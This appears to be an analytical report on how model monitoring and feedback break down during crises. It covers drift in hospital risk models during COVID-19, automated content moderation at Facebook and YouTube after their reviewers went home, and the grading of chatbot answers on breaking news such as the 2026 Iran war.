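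In *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024) produced 269 models from the hospital's 2014–2019 data, using software that builds and tunes models automatically. The average AUC fell from 0.92 in January to March 2020 to 0.87 in April and May, and the average AUPR fell from 0.22 to 0.07. The decline affected many types of model, but all of the models were tested on the same 22 deaths, and adding models does not make up for a small number of patients. The early months of 2020 also seem to have been unusually easy to predict. The average AUPR on validation data from 2014–2019 was only 0.12, and the fall to 0.07 is smaller when measured from that level.

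Kagerbauer and colleagues also tried three ways of making models more robust in advance. They gave recent data more weight, trained only on the last six months of 2019, and put all numerical inputs on a common scale. None of these prevented the decline. A few models held steady or improved during the first wave, but most of those had performed poorly before it.

Retraining on crisis data did not help much either. Andonov and colleagues trained new models on data that included first-wave patients and tested them on patients from June to September 2020. The new XGBoost model had an AUC of 0.907, compared with 0.931 for the old one, and the new neural network had an AUC of 0.747, compared with 0.907 for the old one. They advise hospitals not to retrain too early, in case the change is temporary, and suggest running the old and new models side by side for a while.

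That advice is sensible, but the experiment only weakly supports it. First-wave patients made up about 2 percent of the new training data. The new models also scored worse on their own validation data, almost all of which came from before the pandemic. Something other than the first-wave patients, such as the tuning, may have made them worse.

Whether the Munich hospital's records became more or less complete in the first wave depends on the baseline. The ASA score, the anaesthetist's grade of how ill a patient is, was missing for 19.5 percent of patients in the first wave, compared with 29.2 percent over the whole period before. Andonov and colleagues suggest that anaesthetists attached more importance to the score once the pandemic began. But in Kagerbauer and colleagues' data, it was missing for only 16.3 percent of patients in January to March 2020, so recording had already improved before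 the first wave and slipped slightly during it. Between the same two periods, missing values for body mass index rose from 17.3 to 21.5 percent, while those for C-reactive protein, a blood test for inflammation, stayed at 39 percent.

### Models that kept their scores

*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found no significant decline in the AUC of any of six models that predicted sepsis, delirium or acute kidney injury at two German hospitals. The researchers, most of whom worked for the health software company Dedalus, trained the models on data from earlier years and tested them on data from each year up to 2021. At the community hospital, the sepsis model had an AUC of 0.964 in 2019, 0.955 in 2020 and 0.956 in 2021. At the other hospital, a specialist heart and diabetes centre, the AUC for sepsis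 rose slightly.

This is evidence against a general collapse in performance, but the study could have missed a brief one. Yearly averages would obscure two bad months like those in Munich. The researchers also scored each prediction at the end of the patient's stay, when the record was most complete. A model that became slower to recognise sepsis during the pandemic could still have recognised it by then.

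False alarms can also increase while the AUC stays stable. At the community hospital, the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose every year, from 11.9 percent in 2018 to 17.2 percent in 2021, while sepsis affected 1.7 percent of patients in both years. Even if every patient with sepsis had set off an alert, only about 14 percent of patients with alerts would have had sepsis in 2018, and about 10 percent in 2021. The rise began before the pandemic, but someone who looked only at 2019 and 2020 might have blamed the pandemic for it. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues think it probably reflects the growing number of observations in patients' records.

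*Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality* used US cancer registry data to test a model that predicts death within a year of a lung cancer diagnosis. This model also continued to perform well on patients from the COVID-19 era, with an AUC of 0.840 and predicted risks that remained accurate without adjustment. However, the study could test the model only on people who had been diagnosed, and the paper notes that the pandemic may have changed who received a diagnosis.

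Ordinary change can reduce a model's performance as much as the pandemic did in Munich, but more slowly. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, the AUC of the sepsis model fell by 0.090 between 2008–2010 and 2017–2019, while the 269 Munich models lost 0.05 on average within a few months. Models that researchers built during the pandemic could become outdated even faster. *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests* describes a model that predicted deaths among COVID-19 patients. It did significantly worse when researchers trained it on patients up to October and tested it on those from November and December than when they mixed the months together. A test on mixed months would therefore have overstated the model's reliability.

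### Risk scores for five million veterans

The main addition since then is a much larger study, *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025). The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) scores more than five million veterans in primary care on their risk of being in hospital or dying within the next 90 days. The study recalculated these scores for each December from 2016 to 2020 and compared them with what had happened by the following March. It counted the highest-scoring tenth of veterans as high-risk, a threshold the VA uses in several of its operations.

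| Scores from December | Veterans with the outcome | Wrongly flagged | Missed | All errors | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.76% | 8.17% | 1.94% | 10.11% | 18.3% |
| 2018 | 3.89% | 8.15% | 2.04% | 10.19% | 18.4% |
| 2019 | 3.13% | 8.42% | 1.56% | 9.98% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 2.97% | 8.57% | 1.54% | 10.11% | 14.3% |

Kolla and colleagues conclude that the model's performance deteriorated, particularly around the pandemic. Its positive predictive value fell by 4 percentage points between the 2016 and 2020 scores, which they calculate as 18,288 more false positives. But the model missed fewer people, and its overall error rate was the same in both years.

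The fall in positive predictive value follows almost entirely from the outcome becoming rarer. The threshold flags a tenth of veterans every year, however few of them end up in hospital. In 2016 the model caught 48.4 percent of veterans who had the outcome. If it had caught the same share at the 2020 outcome rate, its positive predictive value would have been

0.484 × 2.97 / 9.99 = 14.4 percent

which is almost exactly what the researchers observed. Other results also suggest that the model ranked veterans about as well as before. Its AUC remained stable, and retraining it without the inputs that had changed most did not reduce the decline. The model did, however, become less well calibrated for the veterans with the highest predicted risk.

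The pandemic probably did not cause most of the change. About two-thirds of the fall in positive predictive value occurred between the December 2018 and December 2019 scores. The 90-day period for the December 2019 scores ended in March 2020, mostly before the pandemic disrupted American hospitals. Kolla and colleagues classify 2016–2018 as before the pandemic and 2019–2020 as during it, so the drop between the 2018 and 2019 scores appears only in their overall comparison of the two periods. The model's sensitivity fell from 50.2 percent for the 2019 scores to 48.0 percent for the 2020 scores, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

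The outcome may also have become rarer either because fewer veterans needed a hospital or because some who needed one stayed at home. A seriously ill veteran whom the model had flagged as high-risk would count as a false positive if they avoided hospital in the winter of 2020–21 and survived. As with the paused loans, the label would be correct, but it would no longer indicate that the veteran hadn't needed a hospital.

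The change also affected a measure of care quality that Kolla and colleagues adapted from a VA measure, the share of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative care visit. That share fell only from 2.9 percent in 2018 to 2.8 percent in 2020. But among the high-risk veterans who had a visit, the share who survived 90 days without being hospitalized rose from 61.2 to 69.1 percent. An official who looked only at the main figure would not have noticed that it now covered a different mix of veterans.

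### When the outcomes became known

| Model | When the outcome label was available | Allowance for missing outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Epic Sepsis Model, 24 hospitals | The study used no outcomes | Not applicable |
| Cancer deaths, Pennsylvania | 180 days after the appointment | No correction, but the researchers discuss missed deaths |
| Deaths after surgery, Munich | At discharge or death | None described; deaths after discharge did not count |
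| Sepsis and delirium, two German hospitals | At discharge, from diagnosis codes | None described |
| Kidney injury, two German hospitals | During the stay, from laboratory values | None described |
| Hospital admission or death, US veterans | 90 days after the score | None described |

The Munich labels are probably the most complete, because deaths in hospital are hard to overlook. Diagnosis codes depend more on staff. If a busy hospital failed to code a case of sepsis, a correct alert for that patient would count as a false alarm. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues suspect that coding practices explain why calibration shifted for some sepsis and delirium models but not for the kidney models.

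The wait for labels also limited how early anyone could have confirmed the problem. For a cancer patient with an appointment on 1 June 2020, the Pennsylvania clinics would not have had a complete label until 28 November. The model's scores were already returning to normal by the end of the year, so a team that waited for outcomes would have confirmed the problem only as it was ending.

The clinics could have seen much earlier that the model was flagging fewer patients and that more patients had no recent tests. Together, these changes would have justified checking a sample of low-scoring patients, though neither would have proved that the model was missing people. Complaints were unlikely to lead to such a check, because a doctor who received fewer prompts could not tell which patients the model had overlooked.

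## What happened when social media companies sent their reviewers home?

In March 2020, Facebook and YouTube sent their content reviewers home to protect them from COVID-19 and let software do more of the reviewers' work. The companies were relying more on their models just as they lost many of the people who checked the results, whereas the hospital models described above mostly kept the same task while the patients changed.

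### How reviews and appeals correct a classifier

Both companies use classifiers, models that estimate whether a post breaks a given rule. The software removes some posts immediately and sends others to human reviewers, who also look at posts that users report. Many flagged posts turn out to be harmless. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers clear millions of videos flagged by the software every quarter. YouTube uses each of these decisions as an outcome label to check and retrain its classifiers.

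People whose Facebook posts are removed can appeal. Meta's *Appealed content* explains that a reviewer looks at the post again and, if that reviewer disagrees with the removal, another reviewer makes the final decision. When a removal is reversed, the company gets a label for an error it would otherwise have counted as a correct removal.

Appeals by authors provide no information about harmful posts that stay up. Facebook estimates how often people see such posts by having reviewers judge the content shown in a sample of views. It calls the share of views that showed rule-breaking content the prevalence. Of the figures Facebook publishes, this is the closest to a random audit, but it covers only posts that were still visible, so it can't reveal wrong removals.

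### Facebook removed more and heard fewer appeals

*Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, by Guy Rosen (2020), Facebook's vice president of integrity, covers April to June 2020, the first full quarter without most reviewers. Facebook acted on 22.5 million pieces of hate speech that quarter, up from 9.6 million in the previous one. The share that software found before any user reported it rose from 89 to 95 percent. Those figures imply that the number software found first rose from about 8.5 million to about 21 million, while the number users reported first was just over a million in each quarter.

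Rosen attributes the increase to better technology. Facebook had extended its automated detection in Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian, and improved it in English. The later figures fit this explanation. Facebook acted on 22.1 million pieces of hate speech in the third quarter and 26.9 million in the fourth, when some reviewers were back at work. If the increase had come from a temporary rise in careless removals, the numbers would probably have fallen by then.

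But a classifier that removes more harmless posts also increases both the number of removals and the share that no user reported. This happened with bullying a few months later. The Japanese edition of Facebook's next quarterly report, *コミュニティ規定施行レポート* (2020), shows bullying removals rising from 2.4 to 3.5 million and the share found by software rising from 13.3 to 26.4 percent. Part of the increase came from a fault in the detection software, which removed comments that broke no rule. Facebook later restored them.

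Facebook removed less content in the areas where it depended most on human reviewers. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) reports that action on suicide and self-injury content dropped from 1.7 million pieces to 911,000 on Facebook, and from 1.3 million to 275,000 on Instagram. Rosen confirms that the shortage of reviewers caused the drop, but says that the company put the most harmful posts first. That was a reasonable way to use scarce staff, but it made the posts people reviewed less typical of all posts than usual.

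Appeals almost stopped. Rosen explains that Facebook couldn't always offer them. The table combines counts from *Facebook’s Transparency Reporting Continues to Obscure the Scope and Impact* (2020), by the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred, with counts from a later Japanese edition of Facebook's enforcement report, *コミュニティ規定施行レポート* (2021).

| Hate speech on Facebook, 2020 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
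|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces acted on | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |
| Appeals | 1.2 million | 29,900 | 41,000 |
| Restored after an appeal | 59,600 | 4,400 | 4,700 |
| Restored without an appeal | 1,000 | 145,700 | 232,400 |
| All restored, relative to pieces acted on | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.1% |

Appeals against the removal of nudity fell further, from 2.3 million to 12,600. The data sheet for Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) shows no appeals on Instagram for the quarter. Hate speech appeals on Facebook returned to about a million in the last quarter of the year.

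ADL asked why Facebook had restored so many posts that nobody had appealed. It gives 59,100 as the number restored without an appeal in the first quarter, but that seems to be the number restored after an appeal, which would make the real jump much larger than ADL thought. The jump probably happened because Facebook let users register disagreement with a removal instead of appealing it. Facebook warned these users that it probably wouldn't review the post again, but Rosen says it did review many of these cases and restored some of the content. If so, the company kept more feedback than its appeal counts suggest, but outsiders couldn't see how many users had disagreed.

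### The missing prevalence figures

Facebook published no prevalence figures for nudity or for violent and graphic content in the second quarter. Rosen says the company had prioritized removing harmful content over measuring it. Reviewers judge posts by hand to estimate prevalence, which leaves them less time for posts awaiting a decision.

The measurement takes a lot of that time. For the third quarter, Facebook put the prevalence of nudity at 0.05 to 0.06 percent of views. With simple random sampling, an estimate that precise would require about 770,000 views:

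1.96² × 0.0005 / 0.00005² ≈ 770,000

Better sampling methods can reduce the number of samples needed, but counting rare violations always takes a lot of work. Even in normal times, Facebook's samples contain too few violations to estimate how common suicide and self-injury content is. Facebook publishes only an upper limit, which was 0.05 percent of views in the third quarter. The number of harmful posts that stayed up could have increased a lot without pushing views past that limit, and this was the category where removals had dropped most.

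When Facebook resumed publishing the nudity figure, the number covered only September because the company had too few reviewers earlier in the third quarter. This means nobody can use it to estimate what people saw in the spring.

*Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020) was the first to publish the prevalence of hate speech on Facebook, which was 0.10 to 0.11 percent of views in the third quarter. Without a figure from before the pandemic, outsiders can't tell whether more than doubling removals reduced the amount of hate speech people saw. Prevalence fell to 0.07 to 0.08 percent by the end of the year, but Facebook attributes that fall to changes in how it ranked posts in users' feeds.

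### YouTube kept appeals open

YouTube also lost most of its reviewing capacity. By its own account, it could have removed only what the remaining reviewers could check, which would have left more harmful videos up, but it chose to let software remove more videos without a reviewer checking them. For violent extremism and child safety, it knowingly accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

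YouTube removed 11.4 million videos from April to June, up from 5.6 million in the previous quarter, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. YouTube expected more mistakes, so it assigned extra staff to appeals. It also stopped issuing strikes, which can lead to a creator losing their channel, for most videos that software had removed without human review.

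Appeals to YouTube rose from 166,000 to more than 325,000, and the number of videos it reinstated rose from just over 41,000 to more than 160,000, according to The Verge Today. Some of those reinstatements may have followed appeals from an earlier quarter. Users appealed about 3 percent of removals in both quarters, but the success rate of appeals doubled from 25 to 50 percent. The simplest explanation is that a larger share of removals was wrong, as YouTube had predicted. Reviewers could also have become more lenient, though YouTube doesn't suggest this in its account.

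So YouTube's feedback grew with its removals and showed that errors had risen. Facebook therefore lost its appeals partly because of where it chose to put its remaining staff. The comparison has limits, because Facebook had far more appeals. In the first quarter it received 3.5 million for hate speech and nudity alone, more than ten times as many as YouTube handled in the second quarter. Facebook might not have been able to review them all, but it could have kept enough staff to review a small random sample and estimate its rate of wrong removals.

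The two companies' priorities also had different drawbacks. YouTube could describe its mistakes fairly well, but it had knowingly accepted many of them, and creators had to wait for it to restore their videos. Neither company could tell from appeals how many harmful posts its software had missed.

### Why few reversals don't mean few errors

YouTube pointed out that users appealed less than 3 percent of its 11.4 million removals. On appeal, reviewers found about 160,000 removals to be wrong and upheld about 165,000. Even if all those decisions were correct, the share of wrong removals could be anywhere from 1.4 to 98.6 percent, because the rest were not examined. If half of all removals were wrong, as in the appeals, there would be 5.7 million errors. This is almost certainly too high, since people who know they posted spam or pornography seldom bother to appeal.

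The lower figure is also unrealistic, because people have many reasons to accept a wrong removal. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that 42 percent of the removed videos had never been viewed, so some of their owners may not have cared. Withholding strikes was fair to creators, but it removed another reason to appeal. Meta warns against measuring accuracy by appeal counts, because people appeal for many reasons and a surge in removals can raise the number of appeals even if the error rate stays the same.

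Facebook's restorations show that such figures can mean little when the process behind them changes. Restored hate speech amounted to 0.6 percent of removals in the first quarter and 0.7 percent in the second. Nearly all the restorations in the first quarter followed an appeal, but almost none did in the second. By the bias identity, the true share of wrong removals could have risen even though this figure barely changed.

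The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found an even larger contrast. In the second quarter, the company removed more than 380,000 Instagram posts as terrorist content and restored 70, or about one for every 5,400 removed. On Facebook it removed 8.7 million and restored 533,000, or about one for every 16. The two services shared content policies, and it is hard to believe that one made mistakes hundreds of times as often as the other.

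EFF attributes the difference to the lack of appeals on Instagram. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 533,000 restorations on Facebook did not follow appeals either. Perhaps Facebook found that one fault had caused a large batch of wrong removals and reversed them together. But EFF is right that users whose posts were removed from Instagram that spring had no normal way to get the decision corrected, and we can't tell from the count of 70 how many such users there were. EFF was especially concerned about evidence of war crimes and human rights abuses, which classifiers mislabel as terrorist propaganda.

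The Oversight Board's *Punjabi concern over the RSS in India* describes one such uncorrected error. In November 2020 a Facebook user in India shared an interview critical of the government, with text warning of threats to Sikhs. Another user reported the post, and a human reviewer wrongly removed it under the policy on dangerous organisations. Software then automatically restricted the account of the user who had shared it. Facebook refused that user's appeal, citing a shortage of reviewers due to COVID-19. The user then turned to the Board, an outside body that rules on the company's moderation decisions. Facebook noticed the mistake only after the Board had picked the case.

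Without the Board, Facebook's statistics would still have counted that removal as correct. But the Board's decisions don't reliably measure Facebook's error rate either. By the end of June 2021, users had sent the Oversight Board about 524,000 appeals, and it had decided 11 cases, overturning Facebook in eight. The Board chooses cases for their difficulty and importance, so its 73 percent overturn rate doesn't apply to Facebook's decisions overall. The Board asked Facebook to publish error rates by country and language.

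A count broken down that way would also test a concern that Marc Faddoul, a researcher at Berkeley, raised early in the pandemic. In Brookings' *COVID-19 is triggering a massive experiment in algorithmic content moderation*, he called the shift to software a forced experiment. He thought it had gone fairly well so far, but argued that machines miss context and do worse in less widely spoken languages, for which companies have little training data. People make such mistakes too, as the Punjabi case shows. His article predates the second-quarter figures and gives no error rates of its own. Global totals cannot test his concern, because a fall in errors in English could hide a rise in Punjabi.

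### Lost reviews also weakened the classifiers

Reviewers' decisions serve as training data, so a shortage of reviewers can make a classifier worse as well as harder to check. At a briefing in February 2021, almost a year after the reviewers went home, Facebook's policy manager Varun Reddy said that the software learns from human moderators, and that fewer human reviews had changed "how effective the AI is over time" (Quartz, 2021). He hoped that the systems would return to full effectiveness in the following weeks and months.

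Facebook's removals of content related to drug sales fell from 5.8 million to 4.7 million in the third quarter of 2020, and those for firearm sales fell from 1.3 million to 1.1 million. Facebook attributed both drops to changes in the amount of human review, which had temporarily made its detection less accurate. It was sending the most sensitive content, such as suicide and child nudity, to reviewers first, which may have left few new labels for drug and gun content.

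The drop in human review probably explains only part of the decline in drug removals, which had already fallen from 8.8 million in late 2019 to 7.9 million in early 2020. Facebook's diagnosis is still useful evidence because the company, unlike outsiders, could see how its classifiers performed on labelled posts.

A single review can also affect many removals. Facebook keeps a database of known rule-breaking images and videos, and software removes copies and close variants of them. If a reviewer identifies one new video that encourages self-harm, the software can find thousands of copies, all of which may stay up if nobody reviews that video. This is one reason suicide and self-injury removals could fall so sharply even on services with plenty of automation.

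If a company keeps retraining its classifier on whatever labels it has, a shortage of reviewers may harm later versions even after the shortage ends. If reviewers concentrate on the worst content, the new labels overrepresent extreme cases and include few of the borderline posts that are hard to classify automatically. A hospital whose staff stop recording outcomes for two months also loses labels, but its model stays the same.

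### Review and appeals after the pandemic

Some pandemic measures lasted for years. In a case about a Holocaust denial post on Instagram, the Oversight Board found that Meta was still applying its COVID-19 automation policies in May 2023. A user had appealed Meta's decision to leave the post up, and software had closed the appeal. The post broke Meta's rules, and Meta removed it after the Board began looking into the case.

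In March 2024, Meta's *Holocaust Denial Post* stated that the company no longer used automation to make up for pandemic shortages. Meta had kept the COVID-19 label on a system whose settings had since changed. It continued to handle some appeals automatically as part of normal operations, and users now received a message describing the outcome as a standard decision by Meta's technology.

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would stop looking for less serious violations and wait for users to report them. It changed its approach again in March 2026, saying that more advanced AI systems would take over much of the reviewing and that it would rely less on outside contractors. MediaPost's *Meta To Rely More Heavily On AI For Content Moderation* reports that people would still make the most consequential decisions, including those on appeals from users whose accounts had been disabled.

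By June, large language models had taken over half of Meta's human review requests, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta planned to raise the share to 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year. A Chinese summary of the same report, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), adds that people still usually handled appeals and that the change could save Meta billions of dollars a year. This time the company was reducing human review to cut costs, not because of an emergency.

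A month later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that people who had lost their accounts by mistake could often appeal only to more AI. This conflicts with the description from June. Practice may differ between posts and accounts, or may have changed in between. The published appeal counts might not help resolve the conflict, because as of late 2022 they left out appeals about accounts.

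Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that the change had gone badly. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the Guardian's report that layoffs had cut some teams by half or two-thirds. Employees also said that the AI systems misread nuance, particularly outside English, and that wrong removals had become harder to fix. These accounts come from a few insiders, some of whom have seen colleagues lose their jobs, and include no error rates.

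Meta responded that, in tests, its new systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and find 10 percent more violations, according to a company statement quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Both sides could be right. Average accuracy across all posts may improve while decisions in some languages get worse, and test results from ordinary months may not hold when a war or an epidemic changes what people post.

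If companies also use AI to decide appeals, reversals become a weaker check on the first decision. Suppose a classifier wrongly removes 1,000 posts and every user affected appeals. Human reviewers might reverse 800 of the removals. A language model that makes the same mistakes with slang or satire as the classifier might reverse only 300. Reversals would fall by more than half, and the classifier would appear more accurate although it had made the same errors.

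## How reliable is feedback on chatbots and AI agents during fast-moving events?

When Meta's software removes a post, a reviewer can compare the decision with a written rule. Chatbot answers are harder to check because they cover almost any subject, including events from an hour ago, and most of the conversations are private. Chatbot developers rely on users' ratings and complaints, samples of conversations graded by people or other models, and public databases of AI incidents.

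### Who is missing from the feedback

Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but few users press them. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers at Google who used the company's internal coding assistant between March and May 2025. The developers rated about 200 of about 36,000 exchanges (0.6 percent).

The people who do respond are probably not typical. Rao and colleagues quote a participant in NIST's workshops who expected that users would ignore pop-up surveys, or that only unhappy users would answer them. They also cite research suggesting that people may not report a problem if reporting takes too much effort or they don't know they can.

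Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, illustrate how large the bias could be. They describe a deployed language model whose ratings were 34 percent positive, although they estimate that 83 percent of its answers were satisfactory. With those figures, unsatisfactory answers would have been about 9.5 times as likely as satisfactory ones to get a rating. The 83 percent estimate comes from an earlier document of their own, so this is an illustration more than a measurement.

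Users' tendency to rate bad answers more often than good ones could hide a rise in errors if it weakened during a crisis. It might well weaken, because users can only complain about errors they notice. Suppose a war doubles the share of bad answers from 17 to 34 percent, and many of the bad answers concern events that users can't check. If users then rated bad answers only 3.8 times as often as good ones, instead of 9.5 times, 34 percent of the ratings would be positive, the same as before the war.

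Developers can also look for feedback in what users type next. Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the mood of users' messages and found negative sentiment in about 7 percent of exchanges and positive in about 1 percent. This yielded far more feedback than the buttons did, but they acknowledge that a user may be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with a subtly wrong one. A third of the conversations consisted of a single message, so there was no later message to classify. For example, a user who gets a wrong answer about whether a road is open may drive off without leaving any feedback.

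Grading a random sample of conversations avoids depending on which users complain, but some conversations may be unavailable to reviewers. Rao and colleagues note that privacy commitments to business customers can stop a company from sharing logs, and that employers can't see what staff do with chatbots on personal accounts. They also report a worry that human reviewers may not keep up with the speed and complexity of live systems as companies add users.

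Even a representative sample can also include too few conversations about a sudden event to estimate the error rate on that subject reliably, though it may be the subject that matters most that day. If graders check 1,000 random conversations a day and 1 percent of all conversations concern a new war, they will see about ten on that subject. Three errors in those ten would suggest an error rate of 30 percent, but graders would find three or more about 7 percent of the time even if the true rate were only 10 percent.

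Models can grade many more conversations than people can. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, used Anthropic's model Claude to sort replies from Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, according to whether Grok had called a post true, false or mixed, or had declined to judge it. On a test set of 100 replies, Claude agreed with each of two human coders 74 percent of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 84 percent of the time. Most of the disagreement was over what counted as "mixed". Claude only had to identify Grok's verdict, which is easier than judging whether it was right.

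Incident databases cover harm that developers may never hear about directly, but only if somebody notices it and writes it up. One NIST participant said incidents were "so dependent on news coverage". Rao and colleagues add that each database has its own criteria, that companies have little incentive to report, and that harm spread thinly over thousands of people may not be visible in any one case. During a war, journalists probably write more about chatbots that misidentify missile footage and less about chatbots that give bad advice on benefits. The number of recorded incidents could then rise while the database became less representative.

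### How chatbots have handled breaking news

Grok has attracted a lot of research because people ask it questions publicly by tagging it under posts. *@Grok Is This True?* counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests on X to Grok and another chatbot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025.

DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) gives one of the most detailed wartime examples. During the June 2025 war, an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport got more than 6.8 million views. Users asked Grok about it 353 times and got 312 replies. At first, 31 percent of the replies wrongly confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport, and Grok sometimes contradicted itself within the same minute. X then added a community note, a correction that volunteers write and rate, under the post. Grok cited the note in 67 replies and its accuracy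 improved, though a few replies still called the video real. These figures cover one viral video, so 31 percent is not Grok's error rate for the whole war.

NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests chatbots on false claims. Its *AI False Claims Monitor* reports that 11 chatbots repeated such claims 28.49 percent of the time in June 2025, and attributes the high rate to that month's surge of breaking news. But its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a rate of more than 28 percent for January 2026, so the June figure doesn't stand out. The tests also aren't meant to resemble ordinary use. According to Euronews (2025), researchers ask about ten false claims in three ways, including one that assumes the claim is true and one that tries to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

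Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that NewsGuard found most chatbots declined to answer many questions about news and politics in 2024 but answered every prompt in the 2025 test. This matters for feedback because a refusal shows up in the logs as a question the model couldn't handle, while a confident error looks the same as any other answer.

Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) quotes a study by European broadcasters that found chatbots "particularly struggle with fast-moving stories". More recent results are better. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots over 14 days in February 2026 with 2,100 multiple-choice questions, each based on a BBC article from the same day, in one of six languages. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6 percent correctly,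 Grok 4 95.0 percent and GPT-5 85.0 percent.

These scores depend on how the question is asked. In a one-day comparison, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 17 percentage points when the chatbots had to answer in their own words. Across the full test, accuracy averaged 79 percent in Hindi and 89 to 91 percent in the other languages. When the researchers added a false detail to the question, four leading models scored between 19 and 70 percent. People who have just heard a rumour probably ask many such questions.

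NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) also found that chatbots did well on 30 questions about false narratives from China, Iran and Russia, though some search engines' AI summaries warranted more caution. Chatbots appear to do worse on elections. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36 percent of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the BBC test. If an answer makes ten separate claims and each has a 96 percent chance of being right, the chance of at least one error is about a third.

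None of this shows that a crisis raises the error rate. Suzgun and colleagues happened to finish their two weeks of testing six days before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Repeating the tests in March would have provided a useful comparison of error rates before and during the crisis.

### Grading answers before the facts are settled

In the sepsis example, the hospital eventually learns which patients had sepsis, at least by its own definition. But early in a war or disaster, the people grading a chatbot's answers may know no more than the chatbot does. Suppose the first reports of an explosion put the death toll at 50, and rescuers later count 120. A grader would mark an answer of 50 correct on the first day and wrong a week later, even though it may have been the best answer anyone could give at the time. Developers need the first grade to judge whether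 the chatbot used its sources well, and the second to judge whether users were misinformed.

Suzgun and colleagues used each day's BBC article as the answer key, which let them grade quickly but made each label depend on a single report. For example, a BBC Hindi article gave India's share of the world's merchant sailors as 7 percent. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary of the study, one chatbot found an English-language industry site that put the share at 10 to 12 percent, and answered 10. The study counted this as an error because it didn't match the BBC article, but the test couldn't show which figure was right.

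Sometimes the best answer is that nobody knows. In June 2025, a post claimed that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. DFRLab examined more than 170 of Grok's replies and found that Grok consistently said it couldn't verify the claim. A grading form with only "true" and "false" as options would give raters no way to record that answer.

Experts don't always agree either. Wack and Warren cite a study by Renault and colleagues in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. The fact-checkers' verdicts matched each other 59.3 percent of the time, and Grok's matched a fact-checker's 57.9 percent of the time. With labels this inconsistent, a moderate change in Grok's accuracy would be hard to detect. Using a model as the grader doesn't solve the problem, because its training ended before the event. On same-day news questions, chatbots tested by Suzgun and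 colleagues scored 51 to 61 percent without web search and 89 to 97 percent with it.

Labels from volunteers arrive hours late. Wack and Warren collected 29,294 posts from January and February 2026 that users had asked Grok to check. Grok replied after a median of 59 seconds. Only 3.3 percent of the posts ever displayed a community note, which volunteers write, and among those that did, the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok. The share was similar for posts about war and geopolitics, at 3.0 percent. However, almost all the posts predate the attack on Iran, so these figures are little evidence of how volunteers coped once the war began.

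The notes are also one-sided, because X displays only those that label a post misleading. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes rating posts in the sample as not misleading, and X displayed none of them. Someone who graded Grok against displayed notes could therefore catch it confirming a false post, but not rejecting a true one. That second error matters in a war, when people may dispute real footage. After a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab, several posts claimed that footage from the school came from Afghanistan or Pakistan, although fact-checkers traced key footage to the school. X releases the undisplayed notes as data, so an analyst could recover some of this feedback.

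A late correction can also make earlier answers look better than they were. Since February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact has questioned several chatbots just before publishing each of its articles and again afterwards. It found 39 major errors in the first five months. After publication, some chatbots corrected themselves by citing the new article, while others repeated the error. Grok corrected a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and then denied that he was mayor. A developer who checked a chatbot by asking last week's questions again would miss errors that users had read but the chatbot had since corrected. To find those errors, the developer would have to grade the chatbot's original answers.

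Full Fact doesn't give the total number of answers, so the 39 errors can't be turned into a rate. Google objected that the test used outdated models through a channel for software developers, and said its consumer website consistently debunked the same claims. OpenAI also said the test didn't reflect the usual ChatGPT experience.

### More corrections in the Iran war, but no count of complaints

The war that began on 28 February 2026 provides some evidence that feedback continues during fast-moving events. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes Factnameh, its Persian-language fact-checking service, which published 92 fact-checks and investigations in the 40 days before the ceasefire. Grok mentioned Factnameh in 3 replies on the day before the war, 147 on the first day and 214 on the second. By 8 April the total was 560, so nearly two-thirds of the mentions came in the first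 two days.

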